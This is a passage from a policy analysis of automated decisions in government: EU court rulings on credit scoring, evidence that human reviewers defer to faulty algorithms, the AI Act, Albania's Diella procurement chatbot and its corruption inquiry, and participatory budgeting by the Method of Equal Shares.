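The Arkansas formula was clearly an allocator, because nurses couldn't change the hours. A system that only produces a score for another person or company to use is harder to classify. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on such a system in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21).

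SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. When she asked how it had assessed her, the agency told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA also argued that it only supplied information, and that its clients made the decisions.

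The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court held that producing the score was itself such a decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application when the score was too low. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant could have been left unprotected, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could have claimed that it hadn't decided anything.

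This is close to Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. The bank had the right to decide, but in practice the score determined the outcome. A supplier can no longer rely on a label such as "decision support", because its legal position depends partly on how its clients behave.

The ruling didn't prohibit credit scores. EU law still allows automated decisions that a contract requires, that legislation authorises or to which the person explicitly consents, provided there are safeguards, which generally include a way to get human intervention, put one's case and contest the decision. The Court didn't say how often a lender must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it. A lender that departs from low scores in 1% of cases probably does, and one that departs in half of them probably doesn't, but the cases in between are unclear. The case was about contracts,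 but its reasoning seems to fit a welfare office that nearly always follows a score, since a cut in benefits affects people at least as much as a refused loan.

### What an explanation has to contain

In February 2025 the same court ruled on what people can ask to know about automated assessments. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet assessed her automatically. The GDPR entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the agency had told her very little.

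The Court held in C-203/22 that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. The Court suggested that telling her how far changes in her personal data would have changed the result could be enough. If the agency believed that an answer would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the regulator or a court, which would weigh her interest in an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy. A government couldn't give trade secrets priority in every case.

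Such an explanation would have helped in Arkansas, though EU law doesn't apply there. To take an invented example, a letter to Jacobs's son might have said, "Your mother lost 11 hours because we scored her at 3 for eating. At 4, she would have kept them." He could then have disputed the score. A letter that also listed diagnoses might have revealed that diabetes didn't affect anyone's hours, and a doctor could have asked why.

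But it wouldn't have explained why people in her group got 35 hours and not 45. The state had chosen that figure for the whole group, so no change in Jacobs's own data could account for it. A person can contest how a system treated her without having any say over its objective. Arkansas residents needed public notice and comment to have that say, and the department had skipped that process.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

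Laws on automated decisions often rely on a person to check the output. The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that most people can't do what these policies expect, because they follow bad advice, override good advice and often can't tell the two apart. The policies may then do harm by making governments more comfortable using faulty systems and by leaving front-line staff to take the blame. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before using the algorithm.

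Experiments give this a good deal of support. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
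| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. (That group had only five people.)

Training may not be enough either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had each taken 20 hours of training in using AI. Some received advice from a language model with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and the others received advice without errors. Doctors who were given the errors scored an average of 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. In a larger experiment for the European Commission by Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair.

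In three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that people followed an algorithm's prediction no more than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, participants were more inclined to follow advice that matched stereotypes about ethnic minorities, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The third experiment tested civil servants, who didn't show this pattern. The researchers suggest that the civil servants were more alert because of a recent scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. If so, reviewers can improve when they know what kind of mistake to look for.

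The best evidence that review can work comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child protection hotline staff see a score for the risk to each child. For a while, the fault made some scores wrong without anyone realising. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had independent grounds to doubt the score.

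The Arkansas nurses had similar advantages. They met people at home and watched them move, while the software had only their answers. The nurses might well have caught many of the cerebral palsy errors if the state had let them.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. So adding a human reviewer to an excellent system can worsen its results. This is a serious argument for delegating to AI when everyone agrees on what counts as a correct answer, as in reading a scan. It has less force for care hours, because the experiments can't show how much help a person ought to receive.

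### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes an AI system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act allows such systems, but developers must manage risks, test for accuracy, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The public body must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before using the system. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

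The Arkansas system would have failed several of these requirements, most obviously that overseers have the power to disregard the output. The Act also calls for overseers to remain aware of *automation bias*. This is sensible, but the case of the doctors in Pakistan suggests that awareness alone won't prevent it. An authority could appoint a trained overseer with full power to override the system, and that person might still approve everything.

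The Act applies to systems that infer how to produce their outputs. Its preamble excludes those that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so a state that copied the Arkansas formula into a spreadsheet might avoid the Act. It would still have to comply with the GDPR, which covers automated decisions whether or not they use AI.

The duties for these benefit systems were due to apply in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027. Standards and guidance weren't ready, so the delay gives authorities time to prepare. But until then, people whose benefits depend on such a system will have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

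### A test for an adviser

Under the SCHUFA ruling, whether a system advises or decides depends partly on how the human reviewer behaves, which can be measured. An authority that calls its system an adviser should be able to show how often people depart from its output, what burdens they face when they do, and what information they have when they decide. Albania has called an AI system a minister, but a title doesn't settle whether a system advises or decides.

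A departure rate of zero is a bad sign unless the system never makes mistakes. But a higher rate doesn't prove that review is working. Suppose a program sets the hours for 1,000 people and gets 100 of them wrong. Here are three teams of reviewers, assuming that a change to a wrong result always corrects it:

| Reviewers | Wrong results changed | Right results changed | Departure rate | Errors left |
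|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100 |
| Know the cases | 60 | 20 | 8% | 60 |
| Change results at random | 8 | 72 | 8% | 164 |

The second and third teams depart from the program's results equally often, but one removes 40 errors and the other adds 64. Review helps only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. To check this, the authority needs some cases in which it knows the right answer. It could insert wrong results into the reviewers' work, as the mammography researchers did, and correct them before they affected anyone. For care hours, where there may be no single right answer, it could send a second nurse to a random sample of homes without telling her what the program recommended.

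When a program's results are harder to change than to accept, the added difficulty can limit how often people change them, even without a formal cap. Suppose a nurse has six hours to review 40 cases, and it takes 5 minutes to accept a result and 45 to change one. Accepting all of them would take 200 minutes, leaving 160. Each change takes an extra 40 minutes, so she can change at most four results a day, or 10%. If the program is wrong more often than that, she must approve some results she knows are wrong. Supervisors who question every change but no approvals would have much the same effect. For recipients in Arkansas, the deterrents to challenging a result included the risk of owing the state for months of care.

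The second and third teams differ in the information they have. The Allegheny staff had heard the calls, while a reviewer who sees only the program's summary has nothing to check it against. Having the reviewer write down her own figure before seeing the program's probably helps, but the extra time removes some of the savings that made the program attractive.

Arkansas could have kept its formula as advice to nurses under this test. The software would have produced a figure of 35 hours for Jacobs, and a nurse who thought she needed 46 would have entered that number with a one-sentence explanation. The state could then have compared nurses' changes across counties, which would have shown whether they were favouring some people. A run of increases for people with cerebral palsy would have given the state a reason to check the code.

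## Albania's AI minister for public procurement

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a chatbot called Diella the title of minister and promised that it would award government contracts. Nobody has yet been able to name a contract it awarded. Arkansas, by contrast, let a formula set people's care hours without giving it a title. Rama's argument for an AI allocator still deserves a serious answer. He wanted one mainly because it would have no relatives to favour, not because it would plan better than people.

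Diella, whose name means "sun", went online in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. On screen it appears as a woman in traditional dress.

### From awarding tenders to assisting officials

Governments usually buy roads, boots and software by inviting companies to bid in a competition called a *tender*. When Rama presented his new cabinet on 11 September 2025, the plan was for Diella to "manage and award" all government tenders, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2025). Rama said Diella would help make Albania a country where tenders were "100% free of corruption".

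That would make Diella an allocator, but Rama also described it as an adviser. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* quotes him as saying that the government was not delegating final decisions, and that Diella would process data and give quick answers, which it did better than people. Enio Kaso, AKSHI's director of AI, gave more detail in MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*. He said the system would help draft contract terms, specify who may bid, set price limits and verify documents, and human experts would sign off at each stage. This is the third of the five degrees of delegation, a recommendation that has no effect until someone approves it.

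Progress since then has been slow. In May 2026 Rama said that local experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, that the World Bank had approved them, and that the government was ready to build the system, according to Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*. In September the head of the Public Procurement Agency, Reida Kashta, still described the project as "in development", ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports. In November, at the launch of a new centralised procurement model, Rama again said that the government was ready to build it.

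The official account of that launch, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar, më shumë transparencë*, says that technology will support every step while humans keep making the decisions. But in his speech, Rama also put the technical specifications, price limits and evaluation of bids "under Diella's supervision". If Diella can block a bid rather than only flag problems, it is more than an adviser and has real power over the result.

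Rama also announced a second assistant, "Gjoni", which would soon join Diella and focus on certain procurement processes. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* reports that he added that, contrary to what the government first said, the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen", and anyone with concerns could check it by hand. This is a considerable retreat from having an AI award every contract, but it may not be final. The headline of 24 Ore's *Rama*, also from November, describes him as aiming for a procurement process "entirely" through AI.

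### What Diella has done so far

The launch included a video message in Diella's voice, reproduced in 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. According to the message, Diella has had more than 3 million interactions with citizens and helped with over 160,000 electronically sealed documents since January 2025. The message mentions procurement only as a future task and names no tenders.

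The program's work with documents may well have reduced corruption. Radio Nacional's *NY Times për Diellën*, a translation of a January 2026 New York Times article, says that online applications ended a long-standing practice of bribing officials for quick paperwork and appointments. But the program doesn't have to choose between applicants for a birth certificate, because everyone entitled to one can have one. Awarding a tender means choosing one bidder, and the others may lose millions.

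The chatbot might never rank a bid, even after AI is used in procurement. Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania, a Roadmap for Balanced Innovation*, understands that AKSHI will buy a separate system for that purpose. In that case, the government would be using the name "Diella" for two quite different programs.

Diella isn't legally a minister. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the president's decree of 15 September 2025 approved a cabinet of 16 people that did not include it. The constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person. Article 2 of the decree made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. It is less clear whether that makes him liable when an AI system wrongly rejects a bid. The opposition Democratic Party has asked the Constitutional Court who would answer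 for such a decision.

Albanian law does leave room for AI in procurement. According to Brojka, amendments from 2024 allow it to help draft calls for bids, support electronic purchasing and auctions, monitor contracts, and automatically freeze or unfreeze a tender depending on the response to a complaint. The amendments don't settle who will monitor the AI or who is liable if it goes wrong. The complaints function looks the most clerical of the four but involves the most control, because a tender could resume without anyone deciding that it should. (Brojka also notes that the EU's AI Act, which Albania will have to adopt to join, might exempt systems that only prepare work for a person to review.)

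The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, seems to have given conflicting dates for when AI will be introduced into procurement. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an official notice that was online by 9 September 2026, reports that she aims to introduce it by the autumn of the following year, which would be 2027. But the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, dated 7 October 2026, reports her saying that its use will begin "within autumn". Both could be true if a small trial came first, or the headline may have left out the word "next". The later date fits the other evidence better, since the government had not begun building the system in November 2026.

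### The argument from cousins

Rama calls Albania, which has about 2.3 million people, a "country of cousins". An official who scores bids there may well find her brother-in-law's firm among them, and even if she is honest, she has to turn down people she will see again socially. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2025) argues that procurement has the same problem everywhere, because the people involved at every stage have friends and relatives and sometimes want kickbacks, and others can influence or threaten those who judge the bids.

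Rama says technology has no friends, accepts no coffees and fears no reprisals. The last is probably the best of these reasons for using AI in procurement. Under a conflict-of-interest rule, an official whose cousin is bidding can be replaced, but the rule can't protect her replacement from threats. A program can't be frightened, and it doesn't need a job or a quiet life afterwards.

An algorithm could also make unfair treatment easier to prove. If it applies one published formula to every bid, a losing firm can recalculate the scores and show that it should have won. The firm would find it much harder to disprove an evaluator's opinion that its plan was "not sufficient". A procurement expert told Brojka that AI could help by replacing such wording with numerical scores.

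The algorithm can be worthwhile even if officials keep some discretion. If they can influence the result only by setting the criteria, they have to do so in a public notice that every competitor can read. That seems better than letting evaluators exercise discretion in private.

### What people choose before the ranking

Suppose a ministry wants a road repaired and three firms bid. A program gives each bid a score of

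score = *w* × 100 × (lowest price / this firm's price) + (1 − *w*) × quality

where *w* is the weight on price and quality is a mark out of 100. Firm A asks for €1 million and has a quality mark of 60. Firm B asks for €1.2 million and has 85, and Firm C asks for €1.25 million and has 95.

| Rule | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price counts for 70% | 88.0 | 83.8 | 84.5 | A |
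| Price counts for 50% | 80.0 | 84.2 | 87.5 | C |
| Price counts for 50%, and bidders need five earlier road contracts | 80.0 | 84.2 | excluded | B |

Suppose that Firm B belongs to a cousin of the official who writes the criteria. Changing the weight given to price can't make B win, because C beats B whenever price counts for less than 75%, and A beats B whenever it counts for more than 60%. But C is a new firm, so the official can exclude it by requiring five earlier contracts, or by setting a price limit of €1.22 million. The cousin then wins even though the program ranks the remaining bids correctly.

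People make each of these choices before the algorithm ranks the bids. They decide which road to repair and who may bid, set the price limit and the weights, and supply the quality marks. In terms of the four powers over an allocation, the program may choose the winner, but people still set the objective and supply the data.

Brojka warns that if hidden corruption helped certain firms win past tenders, a model trained on those results will keep favouring them and make the outcome look legitimate. She recommends filtering out tenders flagged for corruption. This would help, but successful corruption is hard to notice, and the filter would miss any tender that nobody had flagged.

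Kaso's plan does cover some of these earlier choices. An AI that had processed hundreds of road tenders could flag a requirement for five earlier contracts as unusual for the ministry, and a journalist or a losing firm could then ask why the ministry included it. Similar tools already exist. Brojka cites Alice, which Brazil's federal comptroller uses to detect fraud, and a tool that helps Portugal's Court of Auditors. Both are useful without awarding contracts. This use of AI also looks less risky than automatic ranking, since a false alarm takes up some of an official's time but doesn't lose a firm the contract.

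### The investigation of AKSHI

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors, known as SPAK, took action against eight people in a tender-rigging investigation. Tirana Times (2025) reports that they included AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, who were both put under house arrest. AKSHI is the agency that built Diella.

Prosecutors suspect them of helping to manipulate AKSHI's tenders as members of a criminal group. According to Albeu's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj, paraqitet në SPAK për dosjen e tenderave*, they allegedly favoured certain companies by setting unlawful criteria. Prosecutors regard two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiri, as main figures in the scheme and accuse them of intimidating competitors into dropping their complaints.

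One competitor, Gerond Meçe, says that men seized him in August 2025, put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him. They allegedly wanted his company to withdraw its complaints about more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. His account appears in 24 Ore's *OCCRP*, which summarizes an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists.

These remain accusations. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that prosecutors had charged the two officials and two company owners but hadn't indicted anyone. Gazeta Shqip's *Mirlinda Karçanaj shkon në SPAK* says the High Court later replaced Karçanaj's house arrest with a travel ban and a duty to report twice a month, which she was still doing in mid-November 2026. The inquiry has also widened. Albeu's *Helped Ergys Agasi with secret information*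 says an appeals court upheld the house arrest of a former intelligence chief, whom prosecutors suspect of helping Agasi while he was on the run.

Diella's development is not among the suspect tenders, and ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used its platform for wrongdoing. No AI ranked AKSHI's bids, so the case can't show whether an AI allocator would reduce corruption. But if the prosecutors are right, the scheme worked through the criteria and threats to competitors, so an AI that ranked the bids accurately would have chosen the same winners. The automatic complaints system might have made things worse, because a tender could have resumed as soon as a frightened firm withdrew its complaint.

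The people who maintain the program still have relatives they could favor. Erjon Curraj, an expert on digital government whom the journalists interviewed, thinks the main question is who controls the data and who guarantees its integrity. Rigging ten tenders may require bribing ten sets of evaluators, but an administrator with access to a shared ranking program could alter all ten results by changing one setting. That change could also be easier to trace than a bribe, if the program records it and someone outside the agency can read the record.

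The anti-corruption case for an AI allocator depends on checks that would also improve an ordinary tender. The criteria have to be public before the bids arrive, bidders have to be able to recalculate the result, and someone the winning firm can't influence has to hear their complaints. An algorithm that applies the same rule to everyone could then add some protection against favoritism toward relatives, but without these checks it protects only the final step, choosing the winner.

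### One purchasing centre

The centralised model may have a larger effect than the AI. It moves tenders from the ministries to a single specialised body, the Centralised Purchasing Operator, and Rama said in May that ministers no longer had anything to do with them. In October 2025, prosecutors charged the deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku, with manipulating procurement for a €190 million tunnel, according to International IDEA's *Albania* (2025). That is also an allegation, but a minister who has no part in tenders has fewer chances to rig them.

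Genta Vangjeli, the Democratic Party's anti-corruption spokeswoman, objects that Albanian law deliberately assigns different people to set the price limit, write the specifications, evaluate the bids and supervise the contract. Her statement in Noa.al's *Nuk plotëson asnjë kriter* (2025) is partisan, and she offers no evidence for her claim that Rama invented Diella because officials were refusing illegal orders. But her point about dividing the work is sound, and Fama and Jensen made a similar one about companies. If one AI system supervises all four jobs and the prime minister is responsible for it, the people doing those jobs may no longer be much of a check on one another.

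Who runs a procurement body also matters more when it is central. The official notice from September names Jonaid Myzyri as the operator's administrator. SPAK had earlier charged him with violating the equality of bidders. Rama said in May 2026 that the inquiry had found no fault, while Albeu's *Kreu i KPP-së Jonaid Myzyri u vu nën akuzë nga SPAK* reported that a court had lifted Myzyri's suspension from his previous post but that he still had to report to the authorities. He may well be innocent, but bidders who doubt it would still want to be able to check the operator's work themselves.

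Rama argues that procurement had already improved a great deal without AI. In his November speech, he said that contracts negotiated without a public notice fell from 31% of all procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in 2025. He also said that 23% of Albanian contracts had a single bidder, compared with 32.3% in the EU, and that small and medium-sized firms won 93% of contracts in Albania, compared with 46% in the EU.

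If these figures are right, ordinary reforms have opened up many tenders, but the figures don't establish that the competitions were fair. The road contract that went to the cousin had a public notice and two bidders. The 93% is also a share of the number of contracts, not of their value. If 93 small contracts were worth €50,000 each and seven large ones €10 million each, the small firms would have won about 6% of the money.

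### The United Arab Emirates' plan

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced a much broader plan, to have AI agents run half of its government services within two years. The AI is supposed to be an "executive partner" that "analyzes, decides, executes, and improves in real time". Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, quote this description in a commentary that calls the plan reckless.

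They add that the AI would do this without human intervention, but this is their description, not a quotation from the plan. A system that decides and executes is more than an adviser, yet an official might still be able to stop or reverse what it does. So the quoted words fit both the fourth degree of delegation, in which people can override the system, and the fifth, in which they can't.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh don't name a service that has begun to run this way. The people they describe, such as a mother whose childcare benefit an AI agent freezes just before the rent is due, are imagined. Their evidence comes from older systems in other countries. Through Robodebt, for instance, Australia pursued 433,000 welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019 for A$1.7 billion in supposed debts, and a Royal Commission later found the scheme "neither fair nor legal". This supports their warning that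 an automated mistake can reach thousands of people before anyone notices. They are less reliable on Arkansas. They claim that not even the creators of the care formula could fully explain it, but its designer worked through it at the federal trial.

The risk of the 50% target depends on which services it covers. A government might reach it largely with services like renewing driving licences, which, like Diella's documents, are available to anyone who qualifies. Letting AI decide on benefits or residence permits would be far riskier, because someone wrongly refused could lose their home or their right to stay. According to Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, the government will evaluate ministries on their "speed of adoption" and "mastery of AI". A ministry could do well on both while refusing benefits to people entitled to them.

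## Residents' budgets divided by a published voting rule

In April 2023, a computer program divided a million złoty (about €220,000) of public money among 30 projects in Wieliczka, a Polish town near Kraków. The program, much simpler than the one Albania plans for its tenders, applied a published rule to residents' votes and had no other information about what they wanted.

Wieliczka was holding a *participatory budget*, in which residents propose projects and then vote on how to spend part of a public budget. The practice began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989, and by 2019 Europe had more than 5,000 such schemes, according to *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025). In Kraków it has paid for parks and a running club, according to *Citizens' budgets are quietly transforming Poland's cities, towns and villages* (Notes from Poland, 2025).

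Most cities fund the project with the most votes, then the next, until the money runs out. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (Yang, Hausladen and colleagues, 2023) lists several drawbacks of this method. The largest group can take the whole budget, and projects in the city centre tend to win. Proposers also have reason to bundle ideas and inflate costs, because a higher price hardly affects a project's chances.

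Castoriadis had no good answer for the 49% who lose their clinic when 51% vote for repairs. The Method of Equal Shares would give that 49% control over 49% of the money. Wieliczka was the first town to use it. Its inventors were looking for a proportional way to decide elections and only later realised that it would suit town budgets, according to AGH University's *How to please voters*.

### Six voters against four

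*Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* sets out the algorithm, which works like this when people simply vote for the projects they support:

1. Divide the budget equally among everyone who votes. (The money is virtual, so nobody receives any.)
2. Drop every project whose supporters can't cover its cost with the money they have left.
3. Choose the remaining project with the most votes. A supporter who has run out of money doesn't count, and one who can pay only half as much as the others counts as half a vote.
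4. Split the cost as equally as possible among the project's supporters, and deduct it from their shares.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no project is left.

Suppose that ten voters share a budget of €100,000, so each holds €10,000. Six of them want projects A and B, which cost €50,000 each. The other four want project D, which costs €40,000. If the town simply counts votes, A and B win with six votes each, and the four get nothing. Equal Shares gives a different result:

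| What happens | Left to each of the six | Left to each of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone receives a share | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| A wins, and the six pay €8,333 each | €1,667 | €10,000 |
| B drops out, because the six have only €10,000 between them | €1,667 | €10,000 |
| D wins, and the four pay €10,000 each | €1,667 | €0 |

A and B start with equal votes, so their order has to be random. *Tie-breaking* recommends drawing a random order if such a tie occurs and keeping it for the rest of the calculation.

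### The last €10,000

A and D cost €90,000 together, so €10,000 is left. Real elections would often leave much more. In simulations with votes from Warsaw, the basic method spent only 60–70% of the budget, as *Completion of the Method of Equal Shares* reports. The main reason is that some people vote for very few projects, and if those lose, the method can't spend their shares. Residents dislike leaving money unspent when it could have paid for something they voted for, and many governments cut the next budget if officials underspend, according to *Streamlining Equal Shares* (2025).

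The usual remedy is to repeat the whole calculation as if everyone had more money, raising each share by one euro at a time. The program stops when the real money left over can't pay for any other project, or when the next increase would push spending over the real budget. In the example, it stops at once because the €10,000 left over can't pay for B, and that money remains unspent.

Three of A's supporters might also want another project, E, which costs €10,000. After paying for A they have only €5,000 between them, so the program keeps raising the shares. When each share reaches €11,667 they can afford E, and the three winning projects use up the budget exactly. But each of E's supporters has now directed €11,667 of real money, while D's supporters have directed €10,000 each and A's other supporters €8,333. Raising the shares therefore makes people's influence less equal, and larger increases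 have a larger effect. Asking everyone to vote for several projects reduces the need to raise the shares.

A town could also save leftover money for next year, fund the most popular losing projects or, as Chicago did, repair potholes. The City of Opole (2025), also in Poland, lets its mayor decide what to do with leftover money after consulting a committee and considering the votes. That may be sensible for small sums, but if a third of the budget were left, the mayor would have a lot of power over the result.

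### Three votes in 2023

Three towns used Equal Shares that year. *Election Results*, a list on the method's website, gives their budgets, and researchers recounted the same ballots to see what ordinary vote counting would have funded:

| Town | Budget | Projects on the ballot | Winners under Equal Shares | Winners by vote count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wieliczka, Poland | 1,000,000 zł | 64 | 30 | 23 |
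| Aarau, Switzerland | 50,000 francs | 33 | 17 | 7 |
| Świecie, Poland | 1,070,000 zł | 22 | 17 | 9 |

In Wieliczka, 6,586 people voted. The researchers' own analysis, *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (2023), found that 18% of them got none of the projects they had voted for. Vote counting would have raised that share to 28% and left the southern part of the municipality without a project.

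The voters didn't have equal influence, though. Half of them had chosen only one project, and the program had to raise each voter's share from 151 złoty to 313 to spend the budget. Voters who used their whole share therefore directed about twice the average amount, while 18% of voters directed nothing. Even so, the amounts varied less than they would have under vote counting, with a standard deviation 18% lower.

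Pournaras and colleagues report that 1,703 people in Aarau each distributed ten points among at least three projects. The third most popular project, "Wild bees' paradise", lost. It would have cost 40% of the budget, and 34% of voters supported it, so their original shares of the budget couldn't have covered it even if they had wanted nothing else. Twelve cheaper projects replaced it and another expensive favourite. The researchers calculate that the twelve represented 75% of voters, compared with 50% for the two they replaced.

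Funding more projects doesn't necessarily bring more benefit, since seven large projects can be worth more than seventeen small ones. Residents might also have proposed different projects under another rule. Aarau told them in advance that cheaper projects would need fewer votes, and the average proposal was for 14% of the budget, about half the usual figure in 345 earlier participatory budgets. That seems a good result for a town that wants many small improvements, but less good for one that needs a large project such as a bridge.

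The rule can also leave most voters with nothing they voted for. Suppose ten voters split a €100,000 budget equally. Nine want a €100,000 swimming pool and the tenth wants a €5,000 bench. The nine hold only €90,000, so the program rejects the pool and buys the bench. The calculation then stops, and raising the shares doesn't help, because the remaining €95,000 can't pay for the pool. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024) describes a Polish case, the "Helenka paradox", in which Equal Shares would have left 97% of a district's voters without a project. The paper proposes a variant that lets voters overspend within limits.

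### Whether residents find the rule fair

Pournaras and colleagues surveyed people in Aarau before and after the vote. Beforehand, when they saw a made-up example, 54% preferred Equal Shares to vote counting and 45% thought it fairer. Afterwards, when they saw the real winners, 80% preferred it and 89% thought it fairer. Even people who had supported the bees' paradise tended to prefer the rule under which it lost.

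These figures are encouraging but probably too high for the town as a whole. They come from people who volunteered for both surveys, apparently about 250 of them, and the researchers had helped design the process they were evaluating. Only 41% found it fair that popular projects have a harder time winning, which is how the method makes room for other projects. The questions were different, so the answers don't contradict each other, but some people seem to like the rule's results more than how it produces them.

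About 53% said they understood how the method picks the winners. Yang and colleagues found something similar among 180 students in Zurich, who compared results from an invented participatory budget. Before any explanation, 87% rated the Equal Shares result fairer. The researchers then explained both methods in detail to one group. In that group, 49% said they understood Equal Shares well, compared with 87% for vote counting.

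Most of these students preferred the rule they found harder to follow, unlike DeepMind's players, who preferred the one they understood better. The students could see which projects won, so perhaps they didn't need the details to form a view. In Aarau, too, explaining the method changed opinions much less than showing the winners did. But people can like the winners without being able to check that the program calculated them correctly. If about half the voters can't check, they have to rely on others who can.

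### A binding result that anyone can check

Equal Shares is an allocator, because its output becomes the list of winning projects without an official choosing among them. A winning project may still not be carried out. By the end of 2024, Aarau had completed nine of its 17 winning projects and extended the deadline for five. The other three couldn't go ahead, mainly because they turned out to be unfeasible or too expensive.

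The result binds residents, but they keep more control than people had under the Arkansas care formula. The program has no weights of its own for playgrounds or flower beds, so its only information about what residents value comes from their ballots. Losers can also check why their project failed. In Wieliczka, backers of an outdoor classroom that cost 50,000 złoty had only 49,998 left. They could see which earlier winners their money had gone to, and a technical report let them follow the calculation.

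Anyone with the voting data can repeat the count. A free online tool, *Method of Equal Shares* (2023), runs the count on the user's own device, and its code is public. *Participatory Budgeting*, by Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues, provides a library of data from past votes and software for testing other rules on them. According to *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a culture committee in Winterthur, Switzerland, used a variant of the Method of Equal Shares in 2025 that also gave participants "voting receipts", which are useful for people who won't download the data.

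Residents can also replace the rule, but usually only through their council. The City of Kraków (2025) consulted people on proposed changes to its participatory budget, and a study of green budgets in Poland, *Dobre praktyki w projektowaniu zielonych budżetów obywatelskich w Polsce*, praises Łódź for consulting residents while drafting its procedures. Consultations are only advisory, so residents have less power over the rule than over the projects. The rule matters too, because it favours proportional representation over popularity, a choice the city of Aarau made with researchers before anyone voted.

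Equal Shares is therefore some evidence that a community can govern itself even when a computer does the final calculation. An assembly that worked through all 64 projects by hand would gain little control and make more mistakes. It matters more that people supply the preferences, can show that a result is wrong, and have a realistic way to change the rule.

### Who sets the limits, and who turns up

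Officials still decide how much money residents may divide. Aarau's 50,000 francs came to about two francs per inhabitant, so the vote left nearly all of the city's spending unchanged.

Voters also have only partial control over the list of projects. Aarau started with 161 ideas and put 33 on the ballot, after some dropped out and others merged. In Kraków, residents submitted 1,152 ideas in 2025 and the city admitted 737, according to Radio Kraków's *Krakowianie wybrali. Znamy wyniki budżetu obywatelskiego 2025* (2025). Somebody has to reject illegal or impossible projects, but whoever does so gains *agenda power*, and no counting rule can help an idea that isn't on the ballot. Publishing a reason for every rejection would at least let residents challenge the decision.

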